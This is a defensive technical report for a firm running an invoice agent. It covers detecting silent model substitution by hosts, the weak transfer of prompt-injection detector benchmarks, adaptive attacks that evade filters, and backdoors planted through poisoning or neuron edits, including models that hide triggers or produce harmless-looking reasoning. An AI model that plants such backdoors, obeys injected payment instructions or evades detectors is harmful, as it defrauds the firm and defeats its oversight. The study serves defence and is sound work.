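Three identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model gives them a quarter of the time if the two tied answers are equally likely. It gives three identical answers to each of the five prompts in only one of every 4⁵ = 1,024 checks on average. Hourly checks would still produce eight or nine false alarms a year, so the firm should wait for a second or third such result before contacting anyone.

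On an extended set of altered models, B3IT achieved an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the best version of the whole-reply comparison reached only 0.61, and reaching 0.88 with this method cost $67 a year. B3IT detected changes from a single fine-tuning step with an AUROC of 0.87.

The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, showing that on 29 January 2026 the company began sending requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. The earlier field study had no such outside confirmation.

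Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days is a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times that of the earlier study. B3IT may detect smaller changes, but the researchers also chose mostly cheap endpoints, which hosts may alter more often. They counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, so a firm that followed the same rule would not be alerted until four days after a change.

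B3IT requires access to the first token the model produces. It failed on two Amazon endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, and it would have the same problem with other providers that hide it. Border inputs are specific to a model, so the firm has to find new ones after a confirmed change.

### Comparing a host with a reference copy

A firm that rents an open-weight model and keeps a local copy can get the log probabilities from that copy. Zhu and colleagues send the host an ordinary prompt once and generate 100 replies to the same prompt locally. The local copy scores each of the 101 replies by how far down its list of likely tokens the reply's tokens fall, and the replies are ranked by score. If the host runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to have any rank, so its ranks over 100 prompts should be evenly spread. A standard statistical test measures how far they depart from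 an even spread.

Their main measure is the true-positive rate, averaged as the share of substituted replies goes from 0% to 100%. It was between 0.86 and 0.90 when the host had secretly added a prompt meant to switch off the model's safety training. For 4-bit quantisation it ranged from 0.39 to 0.64. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral it was 0.05, the same as chance at a false-positive rate of 5%.

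The ranking is less sensitive to formatting than a text comparison is. The test from Gao and colleagues flagged a Mistral model at one host in every trial because the host's software dropped the space at the start of each reply. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

All these tests assume that an honest host serves the model exactly as the customer would. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, argue that this is unrealistic because honest hosts choose different temperatures, penalise repetition or add a short system prompt, usually without documenting it, and each of these changes the replies. They raised the thresholds of both earlier tests until the tests tolerated such differences. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected a host that answered 10% of them with another model.

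Their own method works because a legitimate setting affects all the replies a little, while a substitute model makes a few of them very odd. A local copy of the model scores how surprising each reply is. The software then finds the temperature at which the batch looks most normal and counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. In one of their settings, the host failed if more than seven replies out of 200 were that odd.

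They tested this on 26 endpoints they had classed as honest, and the highest false-positive rate was 6.9%. With 10% substitution, the method caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. It was almost useless in one of the other three, where the previous version of a Qwen model replaced the current one. An audit costs less than 16 cents and also needs a few minutes of GPU time. The developers of a competing test made the comparison with the two earlier tests and had to adapt both, but the problem they describe is real.

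These researchers disagree about what should count as a change. Chauvin and colleagues hold that any systematic shift in the answers matters to a customer, whatever its cause. Mei and colleagues want to catch a host that bills for one model and serves another, and they tolerate everything else. In their tests, 4-bit versions passed almost every audit that used short replies. The first position seems better for the invoice agent, because a new system prompt or lower numerical precision can also lead to a wrong payment. The second suits a firm that wants to accuse its host of breach of contract, because a false alarm would then be expensive.

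Customers of a closed model have no copy of it to compare with, but those who buy access through a reseller can compare the reseller's answers with those from the maker's own API. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that looks for questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which the genuine model answers consistently and a cheaper one tends to answer differently. The test detected all 155 substitutions and gave no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

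*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a quicker identity check that uses about 120 one-token replies. At the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, the rate of each is 10.6%. That may be good enough for a first look at a new supplier, but an hourly check at that threshold would raise two or three false alarms a day.

### A panel of difficult questions

None of these tests measures whether the model has become worse at its job. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes LiveNerf, an open-source project that tries to measure this. It began about two and a half days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The developer screened 2,336 benchmark questions by asking each one four times. The model answered about 97% of them either correctly every time or incorrectly every time, which makes them nearly useless for detecting a small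 change. The project kept 78 questions that the model sometimes got right and asks them every day.

The model scored 58.4% in the first ten days, then 59.2% and 57.1% in the next two ten-day periods. The standard error of each difference from the first period was 1.8 percentage points, so neither difference is good evidence that the model changed.

The standard error also determines the smallest drop that LiveNerf could reliably detect. The project uses a 99% confidence level, so a difference has to exceed 2.58 standard errors, or 4.6 points. A real drop of exactly that size would go unnoticed half the time, because chance is as likely to make the measured drop smaller as larger. For LiveNerf to catch a drop four times out of five, the drop has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 6.2 points in total. NinjaHawk gives a similar figure of 6.6. The score would therefore have to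 fall from 58% to about 52% before LiveNerf could be relied on to raise an alarm.

The test is more sensitive than that suggests because the panel contains only borderline questions. If answers to the other questions didn't change, a drop of 6.6 points would mean about five more wrong answers among the original 2,336 questions, or 0.2%. The delay is a bigger weakness. A change on the sixth day of a period affects only half of it, so a drop near the limit might not show until the end of the next period, 15 days after the change.

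The project's developer also tested the panel on known changes. Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 lowered the score by 3.8 points, with a standard error of 6.3, so the score couldn't be used to distinguish the two models. The number of tokens in the replies fell by 23%, which was a clearer sign of the change. Setting the model to its lowest reasoning effort lowered the score by 8.3 points, give or take 4.5, and the number of tokens by 62%. Token counts appear on every API bill, so the firm can monitor them at no extra cost. An audit of 80 of the panel's questions found eight answers in the key that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions.

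A firm could build a better panel for its own purposes from old invoices with known correct decisions, choosing the ones the agent sometimes gets wrong. The panel would be too slow to be an alarm, but it could show whether a change detected by another test affected the agent's work.

### If the provider recognises the probes

A dishonest provider could look for test prompts and use the original model only for those. Cai and colleagues warn that known benchmark questions are easy to spot, and so is a customer who sends the letter "x" every hour. A provider could also store old log probabilities and return them. Chauvin and colleagues reply that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That reply is reasonable for a large company, but not for an attacker inside one who has no such reputation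 to protect.

Providers can also unintentionally make tracking more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter. At the prices in the study, this minimum would raise the cost of hourly tracking from 14 cents to about $1.70 a year.

It is harder to catch a provider that sends only some requests to another model. An average over many log probabilities would shift very little, although the individual samples would fall into two clusters if someone plotted them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of requests an audit needs:

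m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one of its replies reveals the substitution, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing the substitution. If δ is 5%, q is 30% and ε is 10%, the firm needs about 100 requests, rising to about 1,000 if ε is 1%. The value of q depends heavily on the prompt and the model, particularly when the only change is lower precision.

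The best protection is to use probes that look like ordinary work. Zhu and colleagues designed their test around real user prompts for this reason, though they haven't tried it against a provider that knows the method. The firm could use old invoices, of which the accounts department has thousands. Log-probability tracking also works slightly better with longer prompts like these than with a single letter. Sending one 2,000-token invoice an hour would cost about $53 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The firm should rotate a few dozen invoices, each with its own reference samples, because a provider could learn to recognise a single invoice that arrives every hour.

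## Do injection detectors hold up outside their benchmarks?

Old invoices are also good material for testing a prompt injection detector, because they are what the agent reads. Firms usually choose a detector by its scores on public benchmarks instead. In October 2026, Liu found that these scores mostly don't predict how well a detector catches injections in an agent's tool outputs.

### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

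To count false alarms, Liu collected tool outputs with no injections planted in them, so that any alarm would be false. AgentDojo, which simulates office agents, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline, both supply the correct sequence of tool calls for every task. Liu ran these calls without a model and recorded what the tools returned, which gave 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

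Liu then planted attacks, reran the same calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. In τ-bench, the attacks went into product names, which an outside seller could write, much as a supplier writes an invoice. The third benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with inserted instructions.

The table shows how many injections each detector caught when Liu set its threshold to flag 1% of the harmless texts in the same benchmark. This favours the detectors, since a firm has to choose a threshold before it sees the texts. The last two rows show general-purpose models used as judges.

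| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge: Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge: Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

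A firm that chose its detector by BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, which ranked thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Liu measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, which means they agreed on the better detector in about 53 of the 105 pairs of detectors. It was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, which could be chance with so few detectors.

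### What the detectors had learned

PIGuard was trained on 1,116 BIPIA texts. Liu's test used different attacks from the same source, placed in the same kinds of emails and tables. A high score on such a test mainly shows that the detector works on text like its training data.

PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that contained one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those that contained one of the other nine, so training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in its published training data. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, which are similar in form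 to the text in the benchmarks.

Unfamiliar text can make a detector unreliable, as one harmless AgentDojo output shows. When the agent changes a password, the tool returns a short record with the message "Password updated." PIGuard gave this record the maximum score of 1.00. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three-quarters of the AgentDojo injections but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. To reduce the false alarms to 1%, Liu had to raise the threshold above the scores of most records like this one, and PIGuard then missed almost all the injections.

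PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7% when the field names were removed from these records, leaving only their contents. Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source. Its false-positive rate on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4% when the text was labeled as tool output instead of "other". Such changes are worth trying because they cost nothing, but they don't fix a detector trained on the wrong kind of text. Without the field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

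Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found the same dependence on training data when they looked at harmless text. They trained three detectors and scored them by F1, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are real) with the true-positive rate R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on text like its training data, but it flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on security topics that the researchers had taken from public collections. Adding harmless examples that resembled attacks to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on similar examples the researchers had prepared, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. None of the three detectors had a threshold that gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the difficult harmless prompts.

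Shire and Kim chose those prompts to be hard, so an accounts department should not expect the same one-third rate. But their simplest detector, which only weighs how often words occur, also flagged 25% of harmless legal text. That result is more relevant to invoices, which often include a page of payment terms.

### False alarms over a whole task

False alarm rates on tool outputs varied even more than detection rates. Liu's detectors, at their default thresholds, flagged from none to over 90% of the harmless outputs. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its outputs.

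| Detector | AgentDojo: outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks blocked | τ-bench: outputs flagged | τ-bench: tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

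ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs in attack-free AgentDojo tasks and would have stopped 69.1% of those tasks. The tasks averaged 3.5 outputs each, so the earlier formula for independent false alarms gives 1 − (1 − 0.301)^3.5, or 71%, which is close to the actual figure. PIGuard flagged nearly as many outputs but would have stopped fewer tasks, because more of its false alarms fell within the same tasks.

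ProtectAI v2 would have looked fine in a test on ordinary prose, where it flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. But detectors that raised more false alarms on one agent benchmark also tended to raise more on the other (Kendall's τ = 0.67). A firm can easily measure false alarms by running a candidate detector over a few thousand of its own past tool outputs, nearly all of which will be harmless, and counting the tasks it would have stopped.

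### Ten injections in a million outputs

Even a 1% false-positive rate is far too high when attacks are rare. Suppose a large company's agents read a million tool outputs a day and one in 100,000 contains an injection. The company uses a detector that performs as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo at a 1% false-positive rate:

- Injected outputs: 1,000,000 / 100,000 = 10
- Real alarms: 10 × 82.2% ≈ 8
- False alarms: 999,990 × 1% ≈ 10,000

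About one alarm in 1,200 is real. If a clerk needs a minute per alarm, checking a day's alarms takes 167 hours, or 21 clerks working eight-hour days, to find eight injections. The detector's F1 would be about 0.002, compared with about 0.9 on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts.

At this base rate, the firm with 10,000 invoices a month would get one injected invoice every ten months and about 1,000 false alarms in between. In the earlier example, one alarm in twelve was real, but injections were assumed to be 100 times as common.

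Horizon-Labs didn't flag any of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs at its default threshold. Its false-positive rate may be well below 1%, but 339 outputs are too few to show it. A detector with a true rate of 0.9% would still get through that many harmless outputs without a false alarm about 5% of the time. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on either agent benchmark, 1,872 outputs in all, but by the same reasoning its true rate could be as high as 0.16%, which would mean 1,600 false alarms a day.

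For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about eight in a million. To show with 95% confidence that a detector has a rate that low, the company would need to test it on about 365,000 harmless outputs without a single false alarm. No public benchmark described here is close to that size, but the company's own agents read that many outputs in nine hours.

### How common injections are on the web

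The assumed base rate is close to what researchers have measured on public web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After reviewing the matches, partly by hand, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or one in 124,000 addresses. Their often-quoted total of about 11,700 pages includes another 2,046 from targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet. The rate excludes those pages because they were not among the 1.2 billion addresses.

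A search for known phrases misses unusual wording, so the true rate may be higher. But few of these injections would seriously concern a company. The researchers confirmed 15,387, and 54 templates account for 95% of them. More than half tell the model to produce useless output, and the most common template asks for random numbers. Thousands of others come from site owners who want to protect their content or detect bots. Only 13, on ten pages, try to extract secrets.

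Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing prompt injections, and the injections rarely worked. The models obeyed them at most 8% of the time when given the page as plain text, and about 1% of the time or less when the page kept its structure.

Google also searched Common Crawl for prompt injections and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and notices meant to keep AI agents away. Its researchers saw little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods security researchers published in 2025. But the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and the researchers expect attacks to grow in scale and sophistication.

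Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks, describes more worrying cases. One page, an advertisement for fake military glasses, contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The team knew of no confirmed case of such an injection fooling a deployed ad reviewer. Two other sites contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to the attacker's account. Of the injections the team detected, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data, but these shares don't show how common injections are.

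All three groups of researchers had to deal with harmless text about prompt injection. More than half of the phrase matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were not injections, and Google found that most matches came from material such as research papers and security articles. Unit 42's report has a notice near the top telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in the report. A detector might well flag that notice, although it is meant to protect the agent.

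Injection rates on the web are a weak guide to the rate in a company's mailbox. Most web injections target any model that reads the page, whereas an attacker who has chosen a particular firm can send it as many doctored invoices as he likes. If one tool output in 1,000 contained an injection, about one alarm in 13 would be real at the same error rates. The firm can't know its base rate in advance, and that rate may stay very low for years and then jump within a week.

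### Injections that a working browser met

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark mainly from pages that a commercial browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They started with about 603,000 pages that the agent's own classifier had flagged, added a sample of pages that matched suspicious phrases, and removed duplicates. Three strong models then voted twice each on whether a page contained an injection. Only 58,036 of about 1.09 million pages got at least four of the six votes.

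These numbers give a rough idea of how a detector performs in real use. Even if all 58,036 pages had come from the classifier, only about one in ten of its alarms would have been real according to the models' vote. The models can make mistakes too, but they would have to be wrong very often to change this conclusion.

The finished benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, and 32,187 of the injections come from this collection. Each pair consists of the same page with and without an injection, so a detector can't score well by learning which kinds of site tend to contain attacks. The researchers tested sixteen general-purpose and specialised models as detectors, along with their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. The table gives results for some of them on pages in HTML, the code of a web page. The true-positive rates are estimated from the published accuracy, using the fact that the test has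 as many attacked pages as clean ones.

| Detector | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

In Shi, Zhu and colleagues' tests of PromptArmor, earlier judge models wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo. Much stronger models did far worse here. Differences in how the judge's question was worded may explain some of the gap. Real web pages also contain many legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text, while AgentDojo's records contain few. Invoices fall somewhere in between, since they include instructions such as "please pay within 30 days".

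BrowseSafe-Guard has by far the best results and costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, a small fraction of what the large models cost. But Chen and colleagues trained and tested it on the same collection, using 29,500 pairs for training and the remaining 9,175 for testing. Given what happened to PIGuard, a firm should treat these scores as evidence only about web pages and test the detector again on invoices. Even on the same pages, its false-positive rate rose to 7.4% when the researchers converted them to Markdown, a simpler text format.

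Format also affected which attacks the models caught. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single text format and 87.7% in at least one of three text formats. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 0.78 in its best text format to 0.38 from screenshots alone. Many invoices arrive as scans, so the detector should get the invoice in the same form as the agent. Otherwise it may approve a text version that lacks an injected line the agent can see in the image.

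Chen and colleagues also had fifteen models check each attacked page for an injection and, in a separate run, carry out a user's task on it. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed the injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked to check it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged the injection and obeyed it on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5.

This means that a model that can recognise attacks may still obey them, though its ability to recognise them is useful for screening. A firm that asked the same model to check each page for injections before letting it work would have caught about three-quarters of the injections that the models went on to obey. But as the table shows, most of these models raise too many false alarms for a firm to block every page they flag.

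### Attackers who revise their attacks

Liu's attacks all came from fixed lists, so Liu describes the detection rates as upper bounds. Adaptive attackers do much better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against such attackers. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI's classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's commercial filter Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. DataSentinel, whose developers trained it against simulated attackers, failed in every case. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario. Using several detectors together didn't solve the problem. Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office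 messages, and a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of genuine correspondence.

Later results are similar. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that read web pages partly or entirely from screenshots. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. That figure exaggerates the effect of adaptation, because fixed attacks already succeeded about 90% of the time against undefended agents, and most defences hardly reduced this. A detector called SnapGuard provides a better comparison because it stopped most of the fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks, limited to ten attempts per page, raised the success rate against it from 16% to 81% on one type of agent and from 24% to 78% on the other.

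Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector on their own attack pages. The success rate of the fixed attacks fell from about 90% to zero, but the detector now flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other, compared with 1.1% before. It had apparently learned to treat pop-ups in general as suspicious.

Replaying old attacks can understate how vulnerable an agent is. The injections in the BrowseSafe++ collection, in their original form, achieved the attacker's goal in 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on which of seven models ran the agent. With up to 64 attempts per task, Chen and colleagues raised this to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five. Attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded less often than attacks on the agent's answer, and worked 8% of the time against Sonnet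 5. A fraudulent payment would be an attack of this harder kind. The agents had no separate detector, so these figures measure the models' own resistance.

### What a filter is still worth

Defenders of screening argue that a filter makes attacks take more effort, and they don't usually claim that it stops everyone. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, writing that detectors are easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated attackers. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their results therefore disprove the claim that these detectors stop a determined attacker, but don't show how much effort the detectors add.

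If a detector catches a share t of reworded attempts, and each new wording has the same chance of being caught, an attacker needs on average 1 / (1 − t) attempts to get one through. At Horizon-Labs's catch rate of 82.2%, that is 5.6 attempts. If 90% of attempts get through, it is 1.1.

Attackers can also download a public detector such as Prompt Guard 2 and test wordings against it on their own computers, at no risk. They may not need access to the firm's own agent either. Zhang and colleagues found that pages adapted to one model still succeeded at least 84% of the time on average against agents built on two other models with the same defences. If the firm trained a detector on its own documents and kept it private, attackers would have to practise on the firm's own systems, where failed attempts leave a trace.

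A filter should work well against the crude injections now common on the web, because a few dozen templates cover nearly all of them. But the benefit is smaller than the detection rate suggests, because models already ignore most of these injections. Gupta and Tembey similarly found that some detectors are best at spotting the attacks a model would have refused.

How the firm uses the alarms may matter more than which filter it buys. The software can hold every flagged invoice automatically, which delays some payments but takes no clerk's time until a supplier complains. For injections the filter misses, Liu recommends adding protection that doesn't rely on recognising them, such as limits on the agent's tool calls.

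The firm can also count alarms by supplier. Suppose it has 500 suppliers who each send 20 invoices a month, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of invoices at random. The chance of any supplier setting off four or more false alarms in a month would then be low enough that it happens about once every four years. A thief who needs 5.6 attempts on average to get past the detector would set off an average of 4.6 alarms first. Real false alarms aren't random, because a supplier whose invoice template triggers the detector will trigger it every time. A clerk can recognise such a template after one look, but the firm still needs to check that supplier's invoices for anything new.

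## Can a harmful change in the weights be told from a harmless one?

A firm can use a hash check or log-probability tracking to detect that its model has changed, but neither method shows whether the change is harmful, and most changes are ordinary updates. A clerk can settle most alarms about prompt injection by reading the flagged invoice, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Neither method detects a backdoor that was already in the model when the firm made its first record.

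### How a backdoor gets into a model

An attacker's earliest opportunity to plant a backdoor is pretraining, when a developer trains a model on an enormous collection of text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned 0.1% of this text, and the finished agent ran a malicious command when a trigger was present. The backdoor survived all later training, including training in tool use. In a model with 4 billion weights, it worked about 92% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request, but only 10% of the time when it was a rare string in an unrelated task. An attacker would need a lot of text to poison 0.1% of the collection, about 100 million tokens according to *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026).

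Fine-tuning takes far fewer examples. An attacker can slip poisoned examples into a data set that other people will use, or can fine-tune a popular model and publish the resulting checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) as an improved version. A LoRA adapter can also carry a backdoor, and a firm might add the adapter to a model it has already checked. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* notes that engineers can inspect code but often treat data sets and pretrained weights as black boxes. *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), discusses how poisoned data sets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

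An attacker who can write to the model file can plant a backdoor without retraining the model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) did this by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers. They chose dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on ordinary answers, and rewrote them to produce a command when a trigger appeared. In one model with 8 billion weights, changing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in a layer was enough. The model produced the command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none without it.

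Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the core idea of this attack on its own in February 2026. Planting a backdoor has taken more skill than writing an injection, but AI agents are reducing the difference. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. The attacker needs access to the weights, which a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide.

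### Why ordinary tests miss it

Syros and colleagues measured how well a backdoored coding agent can pass for a normal one. They fine-tuned two small Qwen models on coding tasks, some of which paired a trigger with a malicious tool call. They then trained the models further on ordinary tasks to restore their skill. The table shows the average scores on two coding benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Clean model | After planting the backdoor | After further training |
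|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4 billion weights, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 9 billion weights, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion weights, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

The smaller model scored higher than its clean version on one benchmark and two points lower on the other, while its backdoor worked in 96.2% of trials. The larger model stayed four to seven points below its clean version, mostly because it ran out of time on more tasks. Syros and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their scores by about five points, so even the larger model's drop would not reveal its backdoor.

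In 11 of 12 test conditions, neither model made the malicious call without the trigger, and in the twelfth the rate was 5%. A tester who doesn't know the trigger therefore sees a normal model, no matter how many ordinary tasks they run.

In another experiment, the researchers tied the backdoor to a tool that only one company's agent software offers. The larger model carried out the attack in 95% of trials with the tool available and in none without it, even though the trigger phrase was present in both cases. A firm that tests a model in a simplified setup could therefore miss a backdoor that works in its real agent.

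A trigger doesn't have to be a phrase either. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a harmless demonstration with models that repair security flaws. The models repair code correctly for any project, but in Linux kernel code they also add a line that prints "Hacked". The trigger is the kernel's file paths and coding style, so there is no secret word to search for. A backdoor in the invoice agent could similarly be triggered by the layout of one supplier's invoices, and a thousand test invoices from other suppliers would not reveal it.

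*You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions two other possibilities from earlier research. In one, the trigger consists of several short strings spread over a conversation. In the other, fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor. A firm could thoroughly test a model with this second kind of backdoor, find nothing, and then activate it by fine-tuning the model on the firm's own invoices.

The models in the *Kerkoporta* study had learned to mention the trigger in their written reasoning before acting on it, and without that step the attack almost never worked on unfamiliar code. Software that reads the agent's reasoning might have caught them. But Syros and colleagues cite other work in which backdoored models produced harmless-looking reasoning, so a firm shouldn't rely on the reasoning to reveal a backdoor.

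### From "Sleeper Agents" to a trigger scanner

Much of the pessimism about backdoors goes back to "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code normally and vulnerable code when the prompt contained a particular year. The backdoors remained after several kinds of standard safety training.

Later work was more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that researchers trained probes on models' activations to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The probes had an AUROC above 0.99, even when their training examples contained no information about the trigger. A firm that runs its own model could use such a probe to stop the agent without knowing what had triggered it. Training a model to behave well while disturbing its internal activity also removed backdoors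 better than ordinary safety training. But these results come from models with known backdoors, and an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

A probe works while the agent is running. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft wanted to find the trigger before anyone deploys the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three traces that their scanner uses:

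- Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. If someone gives the model only the formatting markers that normally begin a conversation, it may reproduce parts of those examples, including the trigger.
- The trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The model attends to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the text, and its output becomes much less random.
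- Approximate triggers often work too. In some models, a single token from the original trigger is enough.

The loss of randomness can be measured as a drop in entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one of them to 97% and leaves the others at 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

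The scanner first collects memorised text from the model and picks out suspicious strings. It then ranks them as likely triggers by how strongly each one produces these traces. It needs the model's files, but doesn't require retraining or knowledge of what the backdoor does.

In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for most of six other models, whose backdoor made them write insecure code. AI News reports that it did better than two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan. But 13 clean models are very few, and a scanner with a false-positive rate of 20% would flag none of them about 5% of the time.

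Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. An invoice agent that always approves a certain supplier's payments would come close to this. An agent that writes a different misleading email each time would be harder to catch. The scanner also needs access to the model's weights, so a firm can't use it on a closed model.

Other researchers have confirmed one of the three traces. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This helps defenders, who only have to find something close to the trigger.

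The evidence on memorisation is less favourable. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a backdoored model reveals its backdoor when it generates text freely. The backdoor responded to users who seemed obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. At this rate, a tester would need about 1,500 texts for a 95% chance of seeing even one related text, and would still have to recognise it. The researchers' scoring method ranked the text second of the 512, behind a string of digits. They tested only this premise, not Microsoft's full scanner. Their trigger was also a manner of speaking, which a model is less likely to memorise than a fixed phrase.

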